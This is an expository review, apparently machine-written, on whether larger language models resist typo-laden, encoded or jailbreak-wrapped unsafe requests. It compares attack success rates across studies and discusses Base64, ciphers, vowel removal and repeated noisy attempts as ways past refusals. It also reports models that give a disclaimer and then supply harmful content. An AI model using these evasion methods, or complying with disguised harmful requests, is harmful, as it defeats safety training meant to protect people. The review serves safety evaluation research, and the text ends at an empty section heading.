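# Whether larger and more capable language models are more or less sensitive to surface changes in unsafe requests

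## What it means for a model to be sensitive to the wording of an unsafe request

Developers train large language models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. Whether a model declines can depend on how a request is written as well as on what it asks for. A model may decline a request in ordinary prose but answer the same request when it contains typos or stray capitals, or when the user has put it into code. A surface perturbation is a change to how a request is written that leaves what it asks for unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether larger and more capable models are less sensitive to surface perturbations than smaller ones.

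One could reasonably expect more capable models to be either less or more sensitive to surface changes in unsafe requests. A more capable model is better at reading misspelled text, so it should recognize a misspelled harmful request as harmful. But it can also follow a heavily disguised request that a weaker model would not understand well enough to act on.

Larger models also gave fewer unsafe answers in one model family and more in another. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, put harmful requests inside published jailbreak text (wording that people have used to get around refusals) and sent them to twelve models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the share of requests that got a harmful answer fell from 70.8% for the version with 0.5 billion parameters to 12.6% for the version with 72 billion. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during a model's training, and their count is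 the usual measure of its size. In Google's Gemma-3 family, *SSP-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, recorded 6.2% unsafe answers at 1 billion parameters, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger Gemma models tended to open with an ethical disclaimer and then supply the harmful content in full.

### Refusals and how researchers count them

A model first learns to write from a large body of text. It learns to refuse mostly in a later stage, safety training, in which developers teach it to decline harmful requests. Developers partly decide what counts as harmful. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 50 models on 440 unsafe instructions and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult content, which OpenAI's published policy allowed. Earlier GPT models had rejected most of these requests.

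The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this term is slightly misleading, because the rate usually counts requests, not attacks. A researcher who tries fifty versions of one request and succeeds once may count that request as a full success. Below, ASR means one attempt per request unless otherwise noted.

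The two rates may not add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor help. In Pal's test, 31.1% of the smallest Qwen model's replies to the wrapped requests fell into neither category. Xie and colleagues avoid a third category by judging only content. They count a reply as fulfillment if it contains substantial material that assists with the request, even if it begins with an apology. They count every other reply as refusal, even one that says "Sure" but offers nothing useful.

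The judge that makes that decision for each reply is usually another language model. Judges make mistakes, but the rule they apply would matter a good deal even if they didn't. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the far smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same benchmark. A judge that labeled answers safe or unsafe rated GPT-5.5 safer, with 3.4% unsafe answers against 5.7% for Qwen. The benchmark's own judge, which checks whether an answer fulfills the request, reversed the order, with 17.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.1% for Qwen.

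A refusal may also come from a filter rather than the model. Companies that offer models over the internet often filter both the requests sent to the model and its responses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates filter blocks from the model's own refusals for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. A filter blocked 17.4% of the requests, and the model itself refused only another 6.2%. So when a researcher compares a small model on a laptop with a large one behind a company's service, part of the difference may come from the service's filters.

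### Light noise and encoding

Light noise consists of typos, random capitals and small character edits that leave the text readable at a glance. With light noise, the sentence "The library opens at nine on Saturdays." might become "Teh libary opEns at nine on SAturdays." An encoding that replaces each letter with the next in the alphabet turns the same sentence into "Uif mjcsbsz pqfot bu ojof po Tbuvsebzt.", which a reader must decode to learn that it concerns a library.

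Even light noise can change the meaning of a request, since losing one letter may turn a word into a different word. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied random character edits in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, and their judge therefore compared each reply with the original request, not the garbled one. If a model misreads the garbled request and answers a different question, its reply doesn't count as a harmful answer.

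Encoding raises a harder problem. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the open model Mistral-7B answered 67% of unsafe instructions in plain form, 2 points more when they were misspelled, and 2% or less under each of four encodings. Most models in the study could not read or carry out the encoded instructions and often produced nonsense, which the scoring rule counts as refusal, so the drop does not mean Mistral had become more careful. Averaging over misspellings and encodings would have made one of the most compliant models in the study look safer when requests are altered than when they are plain. A refusal rate for encoded requests therefore means little without the model's decode ability, which is how often it can recover the plain text.

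Many experiments change more than the surface of a request. Researchers translate requests, add persuasive arguments or set them in fiction. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) rephrased requests in ways such as giving the model a role or asking for less detail, and a request for less detail is arguably a different request. These results are only indirect evidence about sensitivity to typos.

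### Size, capability and generation

"Bigger models" can mean models with more parameters, models that do better on general tests, or newer models. These traits often go together, and studies often treat them as one variable.

Parameter count is the easiest measure to define, but it is not always public. Google does not publish it for its Gemini models. Some models also use only some of their parameters at a time. Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for each token (fragment of text). In Pal's test, Mixtral gave harmful answers to 41.0% of wrapped requests, closer to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (51.2%) than to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (17.4%). Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had less than half the ASR of a Llama model of nearly the same size. Pal concludes that parameter count is a weak guide to safety.

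As training methods improve, size becomes a weaker guide to a model's general capability. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that the best performance open-model developers got from a given number of parameters doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a new model can match one ten times its size that was released about eleven months earlier. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models on factual recall and found almost no improvement over time at a fixed size. A recent small model might therefore work out a cipher as well as an old large one but know fewer facts, so any claim about capability needs to specify which kind.

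A generation is one of a developer's successive releases, and it brings new training data and policies along with any change in size. Xie and colleagues found that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 12% of plain unsafe instructions in its second generation and 35% in its third, though its size stayed the same. The rate for Google's Gemini fell from 33% to 7% between Gemini Pro and Gemini 1.5. Version names don't reliably show whether one model is a later generation of another. Heverin treats GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as contemporary models tuned for different purposes rather than successive generations.

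The cleanest test of size would compare models from one family and generation that differ only in size. Few studies do this. Pal's small Llama models come from release 3.2 and ran in compressed form on local hardware, while the large one comes from release 3.1 and ran on a hosted service. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) came closer by using Pythia, a research family of ten models trained on the same public text. But Pythia models have had no safety training, so Howe and colleagues mostly had to test them on classification tasks that don't involve refusals, such as spotting spam.

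### Level and sensitivity

A model's level of failure is how often it fails, and its sensitivity is how much its failure rate changes when the wording changes. A model that rarely fails can still be sensitive to wording. In an invented example, a small model gives harmful answers to 20% of plain harmful requests and to 28% of the same requests with typos, while a large model's rate goes from 1% to 6%.

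| Invented example | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain requests | 20% | 1% |
| ASR, requests with typos | 28% | 6% |
| Change in percentage points | 8 | 5 |
| Ratio of the two ASRs | 1.4 | 6 |
| Factor by which the odds rise | 1.6 | 6.3 |

The large model gives fewer harmful answers than the small one, with or without typos. Typos add eight harmful answers per hundred requests for the small model and five for the large one, but they multiply the large model's rate by far more. The increase in percentage points measures how much extra harm typos will cause, while the ratio shows that a test with clean spelling understates the risk more severely for the large model.

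Ratios have a defect of their own. A model that starts at 20% can at most become five times worse, while one that starts at 1% has room to become a hundred times worse. Pal therefore prefers the odds, which are the chance of a harmful answer divided by the chance of any other outcome. The change in their logarithm, the log-odds shift, has no such ceiling:

log-odds shift = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

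Here p₁ is the ASR on plain requests and p₂ the ASR on changed ones.

Pal's measurements show the same split between points and ratios as the invented case, although they concern jailbreak text, not typos. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's failure rate rose from 11.8% to 70.8%, or 59 points, and the largest model's rose from 1.8% to 12.6%, or about 11 points. The large model's rate rose slightly more as a ratio (7 against 6) but less on the log-odds scale (2.06 against 2.90). Across all twelve models, the log-odds shift lay between 1.7 and 2.9. It averaged 2.3 for the small models and 2.0 for the large ones, a gap that nearly vanished once Pal allowed for a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. On this evidence, size greatly reduced the failure rate but had little effect on sensitivity.

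Sensitivity is also hard to measure precisely when the starting rate is low. Pal sent each model 400 plain requests, so an ASR of 1.8% means about seven harmful answers. In the invented example, a starting rate of 1% on 400 requests would mean four. If the large model gave two more harmful answers to the plain requests by chance, its ratio would fall from 6 to 4.

### Counting only requests that the model refused in plain form

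Some researchers drop every request that a model already answers in plain form. Howe and colleagues do so because they otherwise couldn't tell whether a model that fails on the changed version is sensitive to the change or could never handle the request properly. Heverin likewise checked by hand that each starting request drew a refusal, then varied it 25 times. GPT-4o gave at least partial help in 4.37% of those trials and GPT-4.1 in 5.28%.

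The large model does better by this rule in the invented example. If typos never turn an answer into a refusal, they turn 8 of every 80 refusals (10%) into answers for the small model and 5 of every 99 (about 5%) for the large one.

Scoring a model only on the requests it refuses in plain form hides how often it fails overall, because a model that answers half of all harmful requests in plain form can still score well on the other half. It also means that models are scored on different questions. In Howe and colleagues' test of harmful questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused 55.6% before any attack and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1%. The small model's score therefore rests on little more than half of the questions, probably the ones it finds easiest to recognize as harmful. Some refusals would also have flipped without any change in wording, because models choose their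 words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) found that the verdict changed on 18% to 28% of unchanged harmful prompts, depending on the model, when he varied the random seed and the degree of randomness. A careful study therefore needs to repeat both the plain request and the altered one.

### Three positions

One position is that larger models refuse unsafe requests more consistently when noise is added to the wording, as Vega and colleagues found in most, but not all, of the model families they tested. Another is that greater capability creates new failures, because a model that can understand a heavily disguised request can also comply with it. A third is that safety training matters more than size, and that a larger model without it has no reliable advantage.

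## The view that larger models refuse more consistently under noise

On this view, larger models should refuse misspelled harmful requests as reliably as correctly spelled ones because they read misspelled text better. Researchers have tested the claims about reading and refusing separately, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### From a typo to a refusal

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. It always cuts the same text the same way. The tokenizer may keep "library" as one token but split the misspelling "libary" into two or three that the model has rarely seen together.

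Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, measured how much unfamiliar fragments matter by keeping the text the same and changing only how it was split into tokens. Across six tasks in 27 languages, random splits lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B by about 24% and those of Qwen3-8B by about 11%. Random splits usually produce more tokens, but when Ghosh and Jyothi kept the number of tokens nearly constant on one task, most of the loss remained. Scores fell less in English than in many other languages, so the loss for an English request is probably smaller than these averages.

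Models can usually work out which word a misspelling stands for. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked models for the standard form of unconventional spellings. Most models got every word right, and only Gemma 2 2B scored below 90%. But the test used single words, and a request full of typos also garbles the context that helps a model guess each word.

It is less certain that a model will refuse a harmful request once it has recovered the meaning. A model can give a harmful answer to a misspelled request only if it understands the request well enough to help, so typos that lead to such an answer cannot have hidden the meaning altogether. Vega and colleagues suggest that random character edits sometimes produce token sequences that still carry the meaning but look unlike anything in the model's safety training, so the model understands the request but fails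 to refuse it. If so, size would help only if larger models' refusals depend more on meaning and less on the exact tokens. That is plausible, but a better understanding of misspelled text does not guarantee it.

Complete misreading can make a small model look safer, as it did for Mistral-7B under encodings. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on harmful requests in plain form and in six altered forms, ranging from added emoji to encodings, and counted misunderstood requests separately from refusals. Llama 3.2 3B misunderstood 28.1% of all the requests and Llama 3.1 8B misunderstood 14.2%. Counting these misreadings as safe favors the smaller model, so this way of counting cannot explain a larger model's better record under noise. Misreading also matters little for the lightest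 changes, since the five models together misunderstood fewer than 1% of requests with added emoji or invisible characters.

### The 2024 size experiment

Vega and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the Llama 2, Phi 3, Qwen 2 and Vicuna families. All but Vicuna had explicit safety training. The models are now old, and none has more than about 14 billion parameters.

The requests came from a 450-prompt version of SORRY-Bench, with ten prompts for each of 45 kinds of harm. Vega and colleagues made 25 noisy copies of each prompt for each of six types of noise, and each copy altered 5% of the prompt's length. Three types replaced, inserted or deleted characters throughout the text. The other three added a single block of random characters at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the same input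 always produced the same reply and any change in the reply came from the noise.

With 25 attempts per prompt, a judge that makes occasional mistakes will often flag a harmful reply where there is none. To correct for this, three of the researchers read 1,220 sets of 25 replies and used their own verdicts to decide how many replies the judge had to flag before a prompt counted as a success. For prompts with replaced characters, they set the minimum at three. If one flagged reply had been enough, about 20% of the sets without any harmful reply would have counted as successes. Requiring three cut that to 5% but missed 10% of the sets that did contain a harmful reply.

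Scattered changes raised the ASR of every model more than blocks of random text did. For Llama 3 8B, the average increase was 12 points with scattered changes and 2 with blocks. This fits the token-based explanation, because a block at the start or end leaves the words of the request intact. Denser scattered noise also tended to be more effective, while longer blocks made little difference.

The table below shows the results for scattered noise by model size, averaged over the three types of scattered noise. The last column applies the log-odds shift to the unrounded rates.

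| Model | ASR, plain | ASR, 25 noisy copies | Change in points | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 29% | 14 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 25% | 11 | 0.69 |
| Phi 3 Mini | 20% | 46% | 26 | 1.23 |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 37% | 20 | 1.07 |
| Phi 3 Medium | 29% | 53% | 24 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 48% | 78% | 30 | 1.33 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 34% | 55% | 21 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 66% | 19 | 0.79 |
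| Vicuna 7B | 41% | 60% | 19 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna 13B | 32% | 52% | 20 | 0.84 |

Larger models tended to be safer under noise, but there were exceptions. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did far better than the smallest one, but the 7-billion version lost about half of that improvement. Phi 3 Medium, the largest of the three Phi 3 models, had the highest attack success rate. Vega and colleagues conclude that size alone is not enough, and they suspect that differences in safety training data explain the pattern. Additional safety training also changed their results more than size did.

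The safer models already had much of their advantage on plain requests. In all four families, the models rank in the same order with and without noise. Phi 3 Medium answered more harmful requests even without noise, and its reaction to noise was not unusually strong.

The log-odds column is better evidence for the view. In the three families with safety training, the shift shrinks with each increase in size, even for Phi 3 Medium and Qwen 2 7B, which are the exceptions on ASR. It grows only in Vicuna. With 450 prompts, differences of 0.2 or less could easily be chance, and only the gap between the smallest Qwen model and the two larger ones is hard to attribute to chance. Still, the direction is the same in all three families, so the larger safety-trained models seem to have been somewhat less sensitive to noise in this experiment, even where they were not safer.

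GPT-4o, presumably much larger than any model in the table, fits this reading. Its ASR rose from 35% to 41% under scattered noise, a log-odds shift of only 0.26. But Llama 3.1 8B also had a smaller shift (0.49) than every model in the table, including the larger Llama 2 13B, so newer training may explain these smaller shifts as much as size does.

Some of the apparent effect of noise comes from having 25 attempts instead of one. Under greedy decoding, repeating a plain request produces the same reply each time. When Vega and colleagues instead sampled Llama 3 8B's replies with some randomness, as most chat services do, 25 attempts at each plain request raised the attack success rate by 15 points. Scattered noise under greedy decoding raised it by 22 points. In both cases, an attack counted as successful if at least one of the 25 replies was harmful.

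There is little later direct evidence. In 2026, Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 on plain harmful requests. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of unsafe answers was 47% at 0.6 billion parameters, 32% at 1.7 billion, 16% at 4 billion and 18% at 8 billion. The steep early fall resembles the one in Qwen 2, but these figures measure failure without noise. The two larger models were also compressed. Vega and colleagues found that similar compression made most models less safe, so the figures may understate the benefit of size.

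Maddula's comparison of two Llama models comes closer to testing the effect of noise, although the models belong to different releases. Across all seven forms of the requests, the 3-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 1.4% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 0.5%. These rates are too low for a useful comparison of sensitivity.

### Evidence from harmless tasks

Researchers have much more data on typos in ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. This evidence is indirect, since solving a misspelled maths problem does not show that a model would refuse a misspelled harmful request, but it does test whether larger models read noisy text better. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that all the language models in the studies it covers performed worse on misspelled text.

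Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They made small changes to school maths problems, using about 100 problems for each kind of change, and counted how often a right answer became wrong or a wrong answer became right.

| Kind of change | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capitalization | 11% | 2% | 5% |
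| Punctuation | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of 13 kinds | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters removed most of the instability caused by changes in spelling and capitalization, but increasing it to 405 billion brought no further gain. The apparent setback on capitalization amounts to about three problems, so it may be due to chance. Size helped much less with negation, which changes a problem's meaning. This supports the view because it suggests that size helps most with the kind of surface change at issue here.

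However, the improvement on maths may not carry over to other tasks. Otmakhova and colleagues changed the wording of instructions such as "use two bullet points". Spelling changes flipped the 405-billion-parameter Llama model between success and failure in 7% of cases, and capitalization changes did so in 10%. OpenAI's much newer GPT-5 did little better, at 6% and 9%. Refusing a request is more like following an instruction than doing arithmetic, so large models are probably less consistent at refusing under noise than the maths results suggest.

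Ghosh and Jyothi found a gentler trend when they changed where the text was split into tokens for three sizes of Qwen3. On questions about a passage of text, the relative loss was 14.6% at 4 billion parameters, 12.0% at 8 billion and 10.8% at 14 billion. On maths problems it was 21.1%, 19.9% and 16.2%. They describe this as diminishing returns, which fits the reading questions but not the maths problems, where the loss fell more between 8 and 14 billion parameters than between 4 and 8 billion. Their multiple-choice tests don't help settle this, because the 4-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the instructions.

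Larger models also did better in several tests that used actual typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), small Gemma models lost 9.9% of their performance at a typo rate of 10%, while large ones lost 3.7%. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without typos, so all models started at the same accuracy. The larger models still lost less accuracy as the number of typos increased.

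Other studies found no such pattern. *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear correlation between size and robustness on standard benchmarks. Gemma 2 2B did slightly better with typos than without them on one benchmark, while two Phi models were fragile, which the study attributes to their reliance on synthetic training data. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of noise by adding one irrelevant word to each question. The smaller of two Qwen2.5 models lost 25% of its accuracy and the larger lost 10%, but the Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost slightly more than the one with 1 billion.

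Comparisons across unrelated models can exaggerate the effect of size. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted* (2026), heavy typos changed 16.0% of the decisions of a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% of those of a model with 9 billion. But among three systems with 4 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 8.0% to 14.9%, depending on their training or method of answering. These factors can therefore matter almost as much as a tenfold difference in size.

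Heavy noise also causes many errors in models well above the smallest sizes. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on school maths. The model's accuracy fell from 94% to 48% at the mildest of four typo levels. Any advantage larger models have in reading light noise may therefore shrink or disappear as the text becomes harder to read.

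### Noise moves refusals in both directions

Noise can turn an answer into a refusal as well as the reverse. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) collected replies to clean and misspelled versions of the same requests from three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and another model compared the replies. In 27 of the 294 pairs that concerned harmful requests, one version was refused and the other was not. The misspelled version was the one refused in 12 of these pairs and the one answered in 15, a split too even to suggest a general push toward compliance. Most of those 15 came when every second word contained a typo, which is far denser than ordinary typing.

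In Maddula's results, by contrast, harmful answers fell overall when requests were altered. With emoji added, 65 of the 343 harmful answers to plain requests became safe, while 26 new harmful answers appeared. With invisible characters, the figures were 102 and 18. Maddula sampled only one reply to each request, so some of these changes are probably due to chance, and the altered requests were also phrased slightly differently. Still, the overall fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that surface changes simply weaken refusals.

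These findings affect how to interpret the experiment by Vega and colleagues, which tried 25 noisy copies of each request. A typo may help or hurt someone who tries a request once, but someone who tries 25 times can ignore the refusals and keep the one answer that gets through. Noise would count in a model's favor only if the model refused nearly all 25 noisy copies of a request that it answered in plain form. ASR can therefore rise even if, in single replies, noise turns answers into refusals as often as it turns refusals into answers. A larger model would do better on this measure if its decisions varied less, even if its average refusal rate was no higher.

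David and colleagues also provide evidence on whether understanding a request is enough to trigger a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B correctly interpreted 98% of the harmful requests in which every second word had a typo, but only 63% of its replies matched the reply to the clean version in substance. Some of these mismatches were in content or detail, not in the decision to refuse, but the model's behavior still changed far more often than its understanding. Better comprehension could hardly have helped, because the model already interpreted almost every request correctly. To refuse more consistently, a larger model would need to base its refusals more reliably on what it has understood. David and colleagues did not test larger versions of any of the three models.

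## The view that stronger models read heavier disguises and so fail in new ways

Light noise rarely stops a model from understanding a request, but many models cannot read an encoded one. On this view, a stronger model fails in new ways because it can understand disguised requests but never learned to refuse them in that form.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this problem mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken* (2023). A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, some of it encoded, while safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples. The model may therefore be able to follow instructions in a format its safety training never covered, and may then follow harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones.

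Wei and colleagues tested three models on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They labeled each reply by hand as an answer, a refusal or unclear, using "unclear" for replies that showed no understanding or missed the topic. The table compares plain requests with one version of the test that used Base64, a standard way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

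| Model | Plain: answered | Base64: answered | Base64: refused | Base64: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, seems to have been unable to read Base64, since it failed on a harmless request encoded that way. This would explain why it answered no more unsafe requests in Base64 than in plain form, one in each case. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered 11 of the 32 encoded requests. Wei and colleagues conclude that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is large enough.

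GPT-4 was weaker only in some respects. Role-play prompts worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, and in two other versions of the Base64 test GPT-4 answered only 9% and 16% of the requests. The two models differ in training as well as size. Because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training details private, Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that scaling alone will not make models safe, since nothing guarantees that safety training will generalize as widely as capability does. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in a simple letter-shift cipher, but the paper expects that a later model might. A model that learns to read a new format also has to refuse harmful requests written in it. The paper calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated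 as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot read Base64, for example, cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

The same results also show a limit to the mismatch. Wei and colleagues think safety training probably included no Base64 requests. If so, GPT-4's refusals still carried over to two thirds of the encoded requests. A model that understands a request can refuse it for what it means, even in an unfamiliar format. The disagreement is about what share of decoded requests models refuse, and whether that share grows as quickly as their ability to decode.

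### Decoding and compliance

To give a harmful answer to an encoded request, a model has to decode it and then comply. The ASR on encoded requests is the product of two probabilities:

ASR = P(decodes) × P(complies, given that it decoded)

The formula is slightly simplified, because a model can sometimes guess the meaning of a request it has only partly decoded. It also leaves out how a model replies to requests it cannot decode, since none of those replies counts as a harmful answer.

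The figures from Wei and colleagues give a rough illustration. If every unclear reply was a failure to decode, GPT-3.5 Turbo decoded three of the 32 requests and answered one of them, while GPT-4 decoded all 32 and answered 11. On that assumption, both models complied with about a third of the requests they decoded, so the whole increase came from decoding. Three requests are too few to establish GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance rate, but the example shows how a model can become much less safe on encoded requests without complying with a larger share of the requests it decodes.

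In the invented example below, a strong model is better than a middling one at both decoding requests and refusing the ones it has decoded.

| Invented example | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain requests | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Decodes an encoded request | 5% | 60% | 95% |
| Complies once it has decoded | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| ASR, encoded requests | 3% | 30% | 9.5% |
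| Change in percentage points | −17 | +22 | +8.5 |

Between the weak and the mid-level model, decoding improves twelvefold while compliance falls by only a sixth, so the attack success rate (ASR) on encoded requests rises tenfold. Between the mid-level and the strong model, decoding improves by a factor of about 1.6 while compliance falls to a fifth of its previous level, so the ASR drops by two thirds. The ASR rises with capability as long as decoding grows by a larger factor than compliance shrinks.

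That growth has to stop for any single encoding, because no model can decode more than 100% of requests. The middling model already decodes 60%. A model that decoded every request would still have a lower ASR than the middling model if it complied with fewer than 30% of them. So ASR can rise and then fall as models become more capable. Researchers who tested only the weak and middling models would conclude that capability makes encoded requests more dangerous, and those who tested only the middling and strong models would conclude the opposite.

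The pattern may repeat with a harder encoding. Suppose the weak model never decodes it, the middling model decodes 5% of requests and the strong model decodes 60%. If the strong model has never learned to refuse in this format and complies with half the requests it decodes, its ASR is 30%, as high as the middling model's was on the easier encoding. If it refuses on the basis of meaning and still complies with only 10% of them, its ASR is 6%. Whether stronger models fail in new ways therefore depends on how well refusal carries over from familiar encodings to unfamiliar ones.

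### Larger models and encoded requests

Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* gives the widest comparison, covering more than 50 models on the company's Phare benchmark. (Phare covered 71 models by July 2026, according to Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs*.) The benchmark tests for false statements, social bias, harmful content and resistance to jailbreaks, using jailbreak techniques that were already public. Larger models were generally safer, but resistance to encoded requests was a "notable exception", which Giskard attributes to larger models being better at decoding them. More capable models, as ranked by head-to-head comparisons of their answers, were also generally safer, again with encoded requests among the exceptions.

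*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports tests of models from eight developers in English, French and Spanish. It finds no meaningful correlation between size and overall resistance to jailbreaks, but less capable models did better on encoded requests. Berenstein thinks the smaller models' better results are probably an artifact, because these models may reject requests they have failed to understand. The report later lists encoded requests among the areas where more capable models are safer, which contradicts the finding that less capable models did better. Only that finding fits the *In-depth Analysis*.

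Phare is also a poor test of what causes the pattern. Berenstein infers that weak models fail to decode the disguised requests, but gives no decode rates. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the jailbreaks, while every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than 50%, and some as few as 27%. Differences this large between developers could create or hide a trend with size, especially when many developers do not publish the size of their models. Giskard also sells security testing for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in claiming that bigger models are not necessarily safer. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance helped fund the benchmark.

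Studies of attacks also support this view. *Assessing Vulnerabilities in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models Through Hex Injection* (Gu and Liu, 2025) reports that, in a small test with unequal samples, Llama models with 70 billion parameters answered far more encoded requests than versions with 8 billion, which often failed to decode them. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* reports that more complex encodings work best against more capable models. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that better decoding exposes models to ciphers that weaker models cannot read, but that when two models decode about equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer.

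The two-factor formula would predict that last result if larger models are better at both decoding and refusing. A larger model can therefore have a higher ASR than a smaller one on a difficult cipher and a lower ASR on an easy cipher.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that stronger Claude models lose less of their ability when they have to work through a complex cipher. A harmful answer from a stronger model may therefore be more useful to the person who asked for it. ASR does not measure this usefulness, so models with the same ASR may differ in how much harm they do.

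Other evidence on size is inconclusive. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models, and all of them gave harmful answers to some disguised requests, a category that included ciphers and foreign languages. Four of the seven had given no harmful answers to direct requests. Larger models tended to have a lower attack success rate across all types of attack combined (a rank correlation of −0.64), but with seven models this could easily be chance, and encoded requests alone could follow a different trend.

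### Low success rates in smaller open models

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that ordinary open models rarely failed when they received encoded requests, which suggests that encoding is not a reliable way past refusals. They tested five models without the new safety training method that the paper proposes, using Base64, a letter-shift cipher and the removal of all vowels. The table gives the ASR for each model.

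| Model | Plain | Base64 | Letter-shift cipher | Vowels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The attack success rate averaged 1.3% across the three disguises, below the 1.9% for plain requests. This looks like strong evidence against the view, but Coalson and Hong did not check whether the models could decode the disguised requests.

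Some of the zeros probably reflect a failure to decode. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B could not decode the letter-shift cipher, so Qwen2.5 14B's zero in the table probably doesn't show caution. Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either and was dropped from that test. Llama 3 8B, its close predecessor, probably had the same difficulty.

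Vowel removal leaves much more of the text intact, and it produced the highest rates. Llama 3 8B's ASR rose from 2.5% to 9.0%, which would fit the idea that a disguise works best when the model can still read the text. The smaller of the two Gemma 2 models failed more often, which is evidence against this idea, but with about 200 requests per model, the difference is about six answers.

Orgad and colleagues also tested two sizes of Qwen model that could both read Base64. They scored each reply from 0 for a refusal or harmless answer to 1 for a fully harmful one, so their figures are not success rates. On Base64 requests, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.139 and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.112. The share of replies scoring above 0.3 was 20.9% for the smaller model and 17.8% for the larger. Both gaps are within the variation between repeated runs, so the larger model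 was neither clearly safer nor clearly less safe.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5 14B. One reported an attack success rate of 1.5%, and the other found that 20.9% of the model's replies scored above the harm threshold. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different requests and judges.

### Decoding and refusal within one model family

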